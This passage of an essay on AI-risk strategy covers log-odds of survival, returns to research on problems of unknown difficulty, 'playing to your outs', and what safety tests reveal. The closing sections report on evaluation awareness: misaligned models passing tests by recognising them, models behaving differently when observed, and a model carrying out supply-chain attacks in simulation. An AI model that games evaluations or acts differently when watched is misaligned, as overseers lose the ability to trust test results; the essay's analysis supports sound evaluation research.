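So far the calculation has assumed that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally in every world. A commenter on a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research is above some threshold T. Effort determines the average quality, m, but luck can make the actual quality higher or lower. If the luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal one, and s measures its spread, then:

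log-odds of survival = (m − T)/s

A project that raises m by d adds d/s to the log-odds, whatever the threshold T is. An optimist who thinks T is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high can therefore agree on how much the project adds to the log-odds, even though they disagree about humanity's chances.

The result depends on how luck is distributed. If quality followed a normal distribution, the same work would shift the log-odds of survival about twice as much when the chance of survival was 0.1% as when it was 50%. The gain in probability would still be more than a hundred times smaller at 0.1%.

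A more serious problem is that research rarely helps equally in all worlds. In the invented example, agendas X and Y each work in only one kind of world. If trial and error is less reliable in hard worlds, as Wentworth argues, a year of ordinary research may also improve quality less there.

Some work could even do harm. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks worlds by the techniques that would be enough to align very powerful AI. At the first level, AI is aligned by default, and at the second, training on human feedback is enough. Higher levels require methods such as AI-assisted oversight or tools for reading an AI's internal workings, and at the tenth level alignment is impossible. The post argues that a technique too weak for a given world at best diverts resources from better work, and at worst makes AI more capable while hiding the remaining misalignment. In the invented example,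 agenda X removes 1.5 points of risk from easy worlds. If hiding misalignment raised the risk in hard worlds from 64% to 70%, the agenda would add 1.5 points there, cancelling the benefit.

Nobody knows the actual level of difficulty, so some modest techniques may still be worth pursuing. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports a rule of thumb from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. He favours any method that goes beyond what the field already does, that others would neglect, and that would reduce the risk in some worlds. The rule works well if failed methods only waste effort, but less well if they make developers overconfident.

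Averages within a group of worlds can mislead too. A 64% risk might mean that every hard world is uncertain, or it might mean that 64% of them are already lost and the other 36% are safe. In the second case extra effort achieves nothing, although the average risk is the same. If the same small shift applies in each world, the average slope is:

E[p(1 − p)] = E[p] × (1 − E[p]) − Var(p)

The last term is the variance, which measures how widely the risk differs between worlds. Treating the invented example as a single world with a 19% risk would give a slope of 0.154. The true average slope is 0.086, because the risk is far below 19% in most worlds and far above it in the rest.

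*Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* makes a similar objection without the algebra. Its author thinks that in many possible worlds the AI problem never arises or solves itself, and that in many others humanity is bound to fail. Assuming we live in the "sweet spot" between them, where effort decides the outcome, may be wishful thinking. The objection is strongest if worlds cluster at the two extremes. If their difficulty varies smoothly, some will be close to the point where a little more work would be enough.

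### Counting progress in bits

In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that people might struggle to see the point of trying to improve it. He proposed measuring progress by the log-odds of survival, because the success curve is a straight line on that scale. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so a project that doubled a tiny chance would add one bit even if the chance rounded to 0% before and after.

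Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked its unit, the bit, which is one doubling of the odds of survival. He imagined a major advance in understanding what an AI knows about the world. If it went extremely well, it might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The odds of survival would roughly double in both cases, a gain of about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky, although the risk would fall by half for one and by about a hundredth for the other. Christiano thinks their real disagreement is about how likely humanity is to fail anyway, not how useful the research is.

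Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Finding the first digit provides about 3.3 bits of information, because it rules out nine of ten possibilities. Someone who thinks there are three dials and someone who thinks there are ten can agree on this, but the first should be willing to pay more for the digit. With three dials, it raises the chance that a random guess will open the lock from 0.1% to 1%. With ten, the chance is negligible either way.

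Bits are therefore useful for describing what a piece of research contributes, but a funder also needs to know where on the curve each world lies. One reader doubted that the unit would help much, because nobody had estimated the chance of success rigorously enough for the arithmetic to be useful. Christiano claimed only that bits gave him a better intuition for the size of an effect and seemed the right way for a pessimist to prepare for good surprises.

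### Why the average number of bits misleads

Maximising the average number of bits can favour an agenda that removes less risk. In the invented example, agenda X cuts the risk in easy worlds from 4% to 2%, a gain of 1.03 bits. Agenda Y cuts the risk in hard worlds from 64% to 54.4%, a gain of 0.58 bits. After weighting by the probability of each kind of world, X scores 0.77 bits and Y scores 0.14. X therefore looks more than five times as good, although it removes 1.5 percentage points of overall risk and Y removes 2.4. The average weights each world only by its probability and ignores the slope of the curve, so a bit in an almost safe world counts as much as a bit in an equally likely world that could go either way.

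A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed that the rule is also inconsistent. Suppose humanity can choose between a 0.5% chance of survival and a lottery that is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. Overall, the lottery offers a 0.55% chance of survival, so it is the better choice on any scale. But someone who averages the log-odds of the two results gets the equivalent of about 0.32%, and so prefers the 0.5% chance. The preference depends on whether the person calculates the log-odds before or after the draw, which breaks economists' axioms for consistent choice under uncertainty.

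The same rule could make people avoid useful facts. Learning which lottery result applies would lower the average log-odds, so it would count as a loss even though nobody's chances had changed. When survival is likely, learning a fact can instead count as a gain. In the invented example, finding out whether the world is hard or easy would count as about 1.1 bits of progress, even if nobody acted on the answer. The geometric mean in Bates's simulation misstated the total risk for the same reason.

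A defender of the measure replied that it is a guide for the short run, and that in the long run people should maximise the probability of survival itself. He compared this to a gambler with limited money who expects many more chances to bet. The gambler shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because a loss would leave nothing to bet with. Similarly, a civilisation with poor prospects might do better to collect small improvements that multiply together than to gamble on one desperate plan. The comparison assumes that more opportunities for small improvements will come, and that no later opportunity will greatly raise the probability of survival all at once.

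Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and ten projects could each double the odds. Together they would raise the chance to about 51%. The first would add only 0.1 percentage points and the last about 17, but the last would achieve little without the other nine. Counting each doubling of the odds as one bit gives all ten equal credit, which could keep people working while the visible gains are still tiny.

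The original commenter also saw a problem with this. Someone who expects all ten projects to succeed should already put the chance of survival near 51%, not 0.1%. Someone who believes the 0.1% figure must expect most of the projects to fail or never happen, so the first one has little value. Thinking in log-odds can help people stay motivated and choose their next step, but it doesn't justify spending most of a budget on a hopeless world.

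### Problems of unknown difficulty

Funders pay for researchers' time, so they also need to know how the chance of success rises with resources. Cotton-Barratt studied this for problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as nuclear fusion or writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, spending D units of resources completely solves a problem of difficulty D, and spending less achieves nothing.

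If D could lie anywhere between x and y, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success after spending z is:

P(success) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose alignment might take anything from 10 to 10,000 units of research. The formula gives each doubling about a 10% chance of success, whether from 100 units to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. But going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes ten times as much research, so each unit adds about a tenth as much to the chance of success. If researchers have spent 100 units without success, they can rule out the lower part of the range, and the chance for the next doubling rises to 15%.

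The model is a starting point for people who know very little. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the essay that sets out the model, asked whether technical progress is really all or nothing. The reader also doubted a related model in the essay, based on a Pareto distribution, and asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had ever followed one. Cotton-Barratt recommends his formula only as a rough approximation over the middle of the range.

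It can be combined with the logistic curve. Suppose the logarithm of D follows a logistic distribution centred on a best guess, D₀. The odds of success are then (z/D₀)^k, where k is larger when people are more certain about the difficulty. Each doubling of resources multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the value of one more unit is:

k × p(1 − p) / z

Here p(1−p) is again larger in worlds where the outcome is in doubt, and 1/z is larger where people have done less work. The difference in 1/z could matter a great deal for hard worlds, because if rapid progress is one of the things that makes a world hard, researchers there will have had less time before dangerous AI arrives. In the invented example, if they had done half as much work as researchers in easy worlds, and k were the same in both, hard worlds would deserve 80% of the weight instead of two thirds. The ranking would then flip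 at a risk of about 94% instead of 87%. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, makes a similar case for working on risks that might come early, because he expects more people to be working on these risks later.

Being less certain about the difficulty lowers k, and with it the value of extra work near the best guess. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies this to people who think a little more work would solve alignment. If a group increases the world's total effort by 20%, and the difficulty could be anywhere in a thousandfold range, the group has about a 2.6% chance of determining whether the problem is solved. If the range is only tenfold, the chance is about 8%. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own work probably won't decide the outcome but may still be well worth doing. A commenter added that uncertainty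 can also encourage people whose best guess is that humanity will fail even with extra effort, because the problem may be easier than it looks.

A very high estimate of a problem's difficulty may reduce the value of working on it less than people expect. In Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of research, difficulty appears only inside a logarithm. If solving a problem might take up to 10,000 times the work done so far, instead of up to 100 times, the estimated value of extra work falls by only half. This holds as long as there is a real chance that the problem is easy. Extra work is worth far less if a solution is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, or certainly far off, like sending people to other stars. So a strategist who treats hard worlds as nearly hopeless needs positive evidence that no easy solution exists, beyond the fact that nobody has found one yet.

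His formula also assumes that more research produces a solution sooner, and that an earlier solution is worth more. These assumptions fit fusion power, which would be useful whenever it arrived. Alignment research is different because it has a deadline: a method that arrives after an AI takeover is worthless. Uncertainty about the deadline makes the two cases more alike, since finishing a year earlier is valuable if dangerous AI might arrive during that year.

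Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for a whole field with many separate problems, meaning that each doubling of resources yields about the same benefit. This fits drug development, where spending on research has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant. But the evidence is mixed for young fields. One study he cites found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If alignment is still a young field, returns to extra effort may diminish more slowly than the law implies.

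The law depends on easy problems being as valuable, on average, as difficult ones. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Both assumptions look doubtful in hard worlds, where solving many small problems may be useless unless we also solve one central problem, such as how to detect an AI that hides its aims. He recommends the single-problem model in such cases.

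### When small efforts achieve nothing

Some problems have a predictable minimum cost. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of success, since $2 million can't pay for vaccinating billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference. Cotton-Barratt describes the general case of a task with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units and another part of unknown difficulty. No amount below 1,000 can finish the task, so the early doublings don't raise the chance of success.

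The opposite can also happen. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units of effort, researchers may find a shortcut earlier, but the chance of success jumps when effort reaches 100,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that returns are sometimes linear. When clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, each bag takes about the same effort.

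When work needs a minimum amount of resources to succeed, the value of adding one more unit is a poor guide to allocation. That value is zero until the total reaches the threshold, even if reaching it would be the best use of the whole budget. Suppose agenda Y in the invented example works only if it receives at least 60% of a field's resources. A field that gave it half would get none of the 2.4 points of risk reduction, and would have done better to spend everything on work that succeeds at a smaller scale. So the calculation that hard worlds deserve two thirds of the weight doesn't mean that a field should give them two thirds of its resources.

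If nobody knows the threshold, the expected reduction rises gradually with funding instead of jumping. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 100% of the field's resources. Giving Y 40% would then have a one-in-four chance of working, for an expected reduction of 0.6 points. Full funding would achieve a reduction of 2.4 points, four times as much for two and a half times the resources. Increasing returns like these favour concentrating resources on one agenda, whereas logarithmic returns favour spreading them among several.

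The threshold applies to everyone's total spending, so no single funder has to reach it alone. A small grant can complete a project that others have nearly paid for, and an early grant can attract the rest of the money needed. But a grant that leaves the total below the threshold and attracts no other funders is wasted, however much risk the project was meant to remove.

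## What does "playing to your outs" mean, and when is it sound?

Some people who expect humanity to lose control of AI choose what to work on by "playing to their outs," a strategy from card games. They look for the few developments that could still save the situation and plan as though one of them will happen. This can be good reasoning, but people also use the phrase to justify assuming that alignment is easy, an assumption that needs a much stronger argument.

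### Outs in card games

In poker, an out is an unseen card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. Suppose a player holds two eights with one card to come, and is sure that only a third eight can win. She has seen her own two cards and four on the table, which leaves 46 unseen, according to Card Player. Two of those are eights, so she has a 4.3% chance of drawing one.

If she has nothing more to lose, she should play as if the next card will be an eight. Without one she loses whatever she does, so her choices matter only if it comes. She should still believe that it probably won't come, because other decisions depend on that, such as whether to pay another £10 to stay in the hand. She would lose the £10 about 22 times for every time she won, so she should fold unless she stands to win more than £220.

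Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering use the phrase too. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), an article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a losing player who can recover only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that destroys the creatures on the table. She should keep one creature safe in her hand and sacrifice another to protect herself, even if this would normally be a poor move. She will lose without the card whatever she does, but if she draws it, these preparations make her likely to win, whereas a player who had carried on as normal would probably still lose.

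Sometimes there are no outs. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a player who needs at least three more turns to win but will lose in two. No card in the deck can help, so the player should concede.

### Ladish's answer to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky urged humanity to aim for "death with dignity" in the 1 April 2022 essay where he proposed counting progress in bits. He meant that people should make a serious attempt at the real problem without pretending that it would probably succeed. He thought that if researchers found signs that an AI was planning to deceive people, and its developers ignored their warning, humanity would fail with more dignity than if nobody had looked. He also thought that people who had made a serious attempt would be better placed to survive if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

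Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted this strategy for the sake of argument but disliked its name, which made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death. Eli Rose had suggested a comparison with the card game Magic, in which a good player who is far behind knows they will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win. Ladish wanted people working on AI risk to have the same attitude. He didn't treat Yudkowsky's essay as an April Fool's joke, because he had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same claims on other days.

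A Magic player can wait for a particular card, but people worried about AI usually have to find an out before they can play to it. Playing to their outs might therefore mean spending most of their time searching for alignment methods, recruiting talented researchers, or looking for policies that would slow an arms race. Ladish also thinks it is reasonable to work on one part of a plan when the other parts will probably fail, as long as humanity can't survive without that part.

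He doesn't think the phrase justifies betting on one clever scheme, or settling for the nearest thing to a solution when no real out is in sight. He also rejects crazy or violent plans, most of which he calls "really dumb and unlikely to work".

Since Ladish considers the two strategies identical, his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly about morale. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant warnings that every plan would fail. One anecdote can't show which name works better for most people, and Ladish was confident only about the effect on himself and people like him.

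### Two opposite policies

About a year later, *continue working on hard alignment! don't give up!* used the phrase quite differently. In that post, playing to your outs means acting as if alignment is easy, on the grounds that humanity is doomed if it is hard. The post argues against this. It recommends multiplying the probability that alignment is hard by what work could achieve in that case, doing the same for the case where alignment is easy, and comparing the two results. Its author thought that hard alignment was likely enough, and a plan for it workable enough, to justify continuing to work on it.

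So two researchers could both claim to be playing to their outs while one assumed the problem was easy and the other looked for something that would work if it was hard. One commenter had opposed Ladish's phrase from the start because people might use it to mean assuming the problem is easy.

Another commenter thought researchers should work on easy alignment for a different reason, that the evidence increasingly pointed to easy worlds. Good evidence of this kind is a reason to give easy worlds more probability, but the belief that nothing can be done in hard worlds is not, because it has no bearing on how likely they are. A doctor who can treat only one of two possible diseases may reasonably give that treatment, but this doesn't make the patient more likely to have the treatable disease.

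### Why some worlds drop out

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made the doctor's reasoning an axiom of rational decision-making, the sure-thing principle. If two actions would lead to the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them.

For two plans, A and B, the difference in humanity's chance of survival is:

P(survival | A) − P(survival | B) = Σ P(w) × [P(survival | A, w) − P(survival | B, w)]

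The sum covers every possible world w. If A and B give humanity the same chance in a world, the bracketed term is zero, so that world adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is.

Planning can set aside worlds where humanity survives regardless, as well as worlds where it is bound to fail, because nothing we do changes the outcome in either. Wizards of the Coast therefore reverses its advice to the losing player when advising the one who is ahead, telling that player to assume the opponent is about to draw the one card that could beat them, because they will win anyway if it doesn't come. Wentworth's argument for planning around the failure of trial and error has the same form. An optimist can therefore have as much reason as a pessimist to prepare for unlikely worlds.

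The principle also helps assess slow projects. *FAQ*, a post from August 2026, defends research on reprogenetics, the engineering of genes that people pass on to their children. The hope is that more intelligent humans would be better at reducing the risk from AGI. A common objection is that AGI will arrive first. *New cause area* argues that reaching an out in 40 years instead of 50 would be valuable even if AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 15.

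Most of the benefit of finishing sooner is in worlds where AGI arrives between years 40 and 50. Before year 40 the project is too late either way, and after year 50 it is ready either way, so finishing sooner matters much less. If AGI has a 5% probability of arriving in that ten-year window, finishing sooner can add at most 5 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival through those worlds. A funder would have to weigh this against the medical and social risks of altering inherited genes, which would exist even if AGI came first.

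### When lost worlds aren't quite lost

The sure-thing principle lets a planner ignore a world only if every available plan leads to the same result there, and few worlds meet that condition exactly. But people tend to ignore a world when its chances look poor. In the invented comparison below, a planner thinks humanity has a realistic chance in 10% of worlds and ignores the other 90%.

| Invented comparison | Plan A | Plan B |
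|---|---|---|
| Added chance of survival in the 10% of worlds judged winnable | 15 points | 0 points |
| Added chance of survival in the 90% written off | 0 points | 2 points |
| Added chance of survival overall | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |

The planner sees a gain of 15 points from A and nothing from B, and so chooses A. But B is better, because its small gain applies in nine times as many worlds. B is the better choice whenever it gains more than about 1.7 points in the worlds the planner ignored.

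The same arithmetic shows when a planner can safely ignore some worlds. If catastrophe were 99% likely in the 90% of worlds, no plan could raise the chance of avoiding it there by more than 1 percentage point. B could then add at most 0.9 points overall, and A would be the right choice. So the planner needs to know whether the risk in those worlds is closer to 95% or 99%, and few people can estimate it that precisely.

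In the invented example from earlier sections, someone who treated the 64% risk in hard worlds as certain catastrophe would dismiss agenda Y, which removes 2.4 points of risk, and choose agenda X, which removes 1.5.

A world also can't be ignored if a plan changes how likely it is. A research plan can't change how hard alignment is, just as a poker player can't change the next card. But whether governments cooperate depends partly on what people do. A company that treats cooperation as hopeless and races to build AGI first may provoke its rivals and make cooperation less likely.

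### Keeping beliefs separate from plans

Which worlds someone can ignore depends on the decision. Suppose a researcher thinks no technical method could succeed in worlds where alignment is hard, and so chooses between two projects by asking which would do more in worlds where it is easy. This is sound if the belief is correct. But if a government then asks the researcher whether to delay a powerful new model, the hard worlds matter again, because a delay could save people there. A researcher who had planned only for easy worlds and come to believe that alignment was easy would give bad advice.

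Harm in the ignored worlds matters too. A plan that adds 10 points of survival in 5% of worlds but takes away 1 point in the other 95% lowers the overall chance by almost half a point. One of Ladish's readers pointed out that life differs from a game, where even a narrow win is better than any defeat and a losing player can therefore sacrifice everything else. A drastic measure might justify a great deal of suffering if it raised humanity's chance of survival by 2 points, but perhaps not if it raised it by only 0.02 points.

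A commenter on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* thinks that people who concentrate on the most hopeless worlds are drawn to plans that have serious downsides and damage cooperation. The commenter's example is the belief that a single safe and capable project should win the race to AGI, which they say led to OpenAI. They expect more cooperative plans to work better in slightly less hopeless worlds and to do less damage if they fail. If the commenter is right, planning for the most hopeless worlds could reduce humanity's chances of surviving in less hopeless ones.

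### Do convenient assumptions multiply?

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay had already rejected the idea that people should act as if their favourite scheme will work because everyone dies otherwise. One of his objections is that people rarely make just one convenient assumption. Each time they learn something that would ruin their plan, they assume it is false for the same reason. For example, someone might assume that progress will be gradual, that AI will reveal its goals, and that companies will act on warnings. If each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being true, all three are true in only 0.8% of worlds. Yudkowsky thinks a person could justify at most one such assumption, ever, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count.

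The 0.8% figure may be too low, because the assumptions could share causes. Yudkowsky himself raises this objection to forecasts that multiply many stages. For instance, gradual progress would give AI more chances to reveal its goals while still weak, and give companies more time to react. If the second assumption had a 50% chance given the first, and the third had a 70% chance given both, all three would hold in 7% of worlds. So someone who relies on several assumptions can answer Yudkowsky only by explaining what connects them.

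Ladish replies that some unlikely things are necessary for survival, which makes them different from assumptions people choose because they are comforting. Suppose humanity can survive only if three independent things go right, and each has a 20% chance. A project that raises one of those chances to 40% doubles the chance of survival, from 0.8% to 1.6%, and could be the best project available. But a researcher who took the other two for granted would expect a gain of 20 percentage points, 25 times the actual gain, and might turn down a more useful project as a result.

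### What do surviving worlds look like?

Yudkowsky also argues that people who adopt convenient assumptions misjudge how humanity would survive. In most worlds where it does, he thinks, people accept how bad their situation is and do what they can about it. Then something turns out better than expected, and they have the resources and good judgement to use it. He considers this more likely than the specific luck that someone's plan requires. He adds that surprises in a difficult field are usually bad. For example, an engineer who misunderstands rocketry is more likely to see the rocket explode than fly on half the fuel.

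*Success without dignity* describes a different way to survive, in which it turns out to be cheap and easy to make AIs of roughly human ability do what their operators intend. The post says this might happen, but also considers it plausible that the task will be "fiendishly hard". If it is easy, aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones, putting people in a good position to stop anyone from releasing dangerous systems. Humanity might then survive without much of the realism that Yudkowsky considers important.

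This possibility weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because people in most surviving worlds may simply have been lucky. A researcher deciding what to do needs to know what would help in worlds that could go either way, and the habits of all the survivors are a poor guide to that. But the possibility gives little support to assuming that alignment is easy, because worlds where humanity survives without extra effort have little effect on the comparison.

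### Do desperate schemes usually do harm?

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate untested plans. He claims that in a complicated and unfamiliar field, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has almost none, and even one that seems certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance. He gives no data for these figures, and they are too severe to use as a general rule. But there is good reason to discount plans made for hoped-for worlds more heavily than others, because their inventors have already decided to ignore some of the ways they could fail. In the comparison of plans A and B, lowering the estimate for A by a third would cut its overall benefit from 1.5 points to 1.

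Yudkowsky also expects desperate schemes to do harm. They take money and people away from better work, and make belief in AI risk look like a sign of poor judgement. If the people behind them lie, nobody will trust them when a real opportunity to coordinate arises. He compares such schemes to robbing a bank to help the poor, which seems beneficial only if you ignore what happens when the robber is caught or when others do the same.

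Ladish agrees that such plans are bad, but when he wrote he was more worried that too few people were trying to make good ones. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replied that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment. A slogan could therefore do more harm than good even if it led many people to do useful work and only a few to act recklessly. Ladish accepted the concern but suggested that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example isn't very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people.

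### Nobody knows all the outs

A poker player can count the cards that would save her, but several of Ladish's readers objected that people don't know all their outs in real life. An apparent out may not be one, and the outs people have noticed may be a small fraction of those that exist. Someone who sacrifices everything for a known out may therefore destroy better ones without realising it.

Suppose a card player knows of two cards among the 46 that would save her, and gives up her other cards to prepare for those two. If she has overlooked six more that would have won with the cards she gave up, she has traded a 13% chance for a 4.3% chance. If she had known about all eight, she might have found a way to keep most of them useful.

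One reader added that an out might be the next few turns going less badly than expected. A player who could be wrong about how badly the game is going should usually keep making ordinary good moves. For AI, that means work that would help in many situations, such as making AI systems easier to inspect or improving communication between governments. Another commenter compared this work to cleaning up code before anyone knows where the bugs are.

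A defender of Ladish's phrase admitted they knew of no outs, but was working on things that outs might require. Playing to your outs in this way is much less like waiting for a card and close to the broad preparation that Yudkowsky recommends.

Wizards of the Coast also accepts that outs can be hard to identify. It advises a losing player who can't see any to make the game more complicated, because the opponent may then make a mistake. This is good advice when defeat is otherwise certain, since confusion can't make the result worse. It transfers badly to AI. In the invented example, humanity survives in 36% of hard worlds, so people there have a lot to lose. They would also have to cope with the confusion themselves, possibly against an AI that handled it better.

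According to one reader in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, good strategists try to see the world as accurately as possible while they look for ideas or events that could save it. They prefer plans that already seem likely to work, or that would work in many situations. If no such plan exists, they choose one that needs a single piece of luck, preferably a fairly likely one. Bad strategists, in this reader's view, decide that the true situation is hopeless and therefore feel free to believe something better. They add one optimistic assumption after another, though they wouldn't bet money on any of them.

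### A test for a plan

A researcher who is thinking of playing to an out could compare the plan with the best alternative use of the same time and money:

1. Identify the worlds where the two plans would give humanity different chances of survival.
2. Estimate how likely those worlds are, using probabilities the researcher would be willing to bet on. If the plan needs several things to be true, estimate the chance of each one given the ones before it.
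3. Work out how large a benefit the alternative would need in the other worlds to be the better choice. Ignore those worlds only if a benefit that large is implausible.
4. Subtract any harm the plan would do, including in worlds where it fails. Count lost trust and lost opportunities, and allow for outs that nobody has noticed yet.
5. Explain the plan to a critical colleague, with its true odds. If it still looks better than the alternative, it is worth trying even if it will probably fail.

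## Can we tell which kind of world this is, and what is knowing worth?

Before choosing a strategy, people working on AI safety can try to learn whether they are in a hard world by testing models and studying how training shapes the models' goals. This research is worth doing if the evidence could distinguish hard worlds from easy ones and the answer could change what people do.

### What certainty would be worth

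In the invented example, a funder who doesn't know which kind of world this is should choose agenda Y, which works only in hard worlds and removes 2.4 percentage points of risk overall. A funder who could find out first would choose Y if the world was hard and agenda X if it was easy. X removes 1.5 points in easy worlds, so the total would rise to 3.9:

Value of certain knowledge = 3.9 − 2.4 = 1.5 points

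If both agendas achieve results in proportion to their funding, the funder could spend up to 38% of the budget on finding out for certain which kind of world this is and do no worse than by choosing Y immediately.

Bates recommended that funders spend significantly more on finding out whether this is a high-risk or a low-risk world. Bates thought the most useful question was whether humanity could prevent a takeover by an AI that already had substantial resources. In Bates's survey, self-described experts put the chance of people containing a misbehaving AI at about one in four, while other respondents put it at about one in two. The two groups disagreed more on this question than on any other.

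Knowing which kind of world this is can be worth much more to someone with a bigger decision to make. Suppose a government could remove all the risk by halting AI development, but losing the benefits would be as bad as a 30% risk. At the average risk of 19%, it wouldn't halt. If it knew this was a hard world, with a 64% risk, it would halt and gain 34 percentage points. Hard worlds have a 25% probability, so knowing for certain is worth 8.5 points to the government, more than five times its value to the funder.

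### Why a good result may mean little

No real test gives certainty. Suppose a test of an AI's behaviour gives a reassuring result in 95% of easy worlds and 80% of hard ones. After a reassuring result, the chance of a hard world is:

(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.22

The result lowers the chance only from 25% to 22%. The funder should switch to X only if the chance falls below about 17%, and an alarming result would favour Y even more. The funder would therefore choose Y whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to them.

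The 80% figure is high because an AI in a hard world is probably both misaligned and capable, so it may have a motive to pass the test and the ability to do it. Behavioural evidence is therefore likely to be weakest in the worlds where most of the risk lies.

A test is more informative if its result is much more likely in one kind of world than in the other. In an easy world, the chance that an AI passes is already 95%, so the test can be improved mainly by making it harder for a misaligned AI to pass.

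| Invented example: how often the test reassures in hard worlds | Chance of a hard world after a reassuring result | Better agenda after that result | Value of the test to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | Y | 0 |
| 50% | 15% | X | 0.2 points |
| 30% | 10% | X | 0.7 points |
| 0% | 0% | X | 1.4 points |

Researchers can estimate the first column by running the test on models they have deliberately misaligned, though this misalignment may be easier to detect than the kind that arises naturally.

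An alarming result from even the weakest test in the table is enough for the government to halt. Such a result occurs in 20% of hard worlds and 5% of easy ones, so it raises the chance of a hard world to 57% and the risk of catastrophe to 38%. The test is worth about 0.7 points to the government but nothing to the funder.

More tests help if they can fail for different reasons. Reassuring results from three independent tests of the weakest kind would lower the chance of a hard world to just under 17%, barely enough to change the funder's mind. But if one ability, such as recognising tests, lets a misaligned AI pass all three, the second and third results add almost nothing to the first.

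A perfect test record could even be a bad sign. Suppose that in 80% of hard worlds the AI recognises every test and passes them all, while in easy worlds a well-meaning AI fails each test 5% of the time through unrelated mistakes. It would pass ten tests in a row in only 60% of easy worlds, so ten passes would raise the chance of a hard world from 25% to 31%. This result depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated, but the general worry already comes up in practice. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* disputes OpenAI's view that some of the model's improved behaviour is good news and not a warning sign.

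### Can models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. They collected 413 records of AI evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which kind each record was. Each model answered up to five questions, which the researchers chose to bring out its ability as fully as possible. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

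The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. Models may notice less when nobody asks them, so the researchers treat the scores as an upper limit. But a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly. The scores also depend on which records are used. All the models tended to see conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and such differences can change which model ranks highest.

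Models also bring up the possibility of a test unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's 2026 tests, Astra's notes showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded little from Astra's good behaviour because of this high awareness and because it had only three days for its tests.

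A model's written notes may reveal only part of what it registers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six smaller models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In all six, a simple detector reading the model's internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the detector's reading barely predicted which answers would contain one. The test questions and chats also differed in style, so the detector may have picked up more than a suspicion of being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often talked about being tested.

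A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between when they thought they were observed and when they didn't. Another study it cites found that voicing a suspicion of being tested had little effect on what models did. But Li and colleagues point to several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signs of awareness changed how safely models behaved. So awareness can affect results, but a high rate of it doesn't show that a particular result is false.

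Awareness can also make bad behaviour look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation, and that the model had often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and had sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted against real systems. AISI is running further experiments to test how much the belief affects Astra's behaviour.

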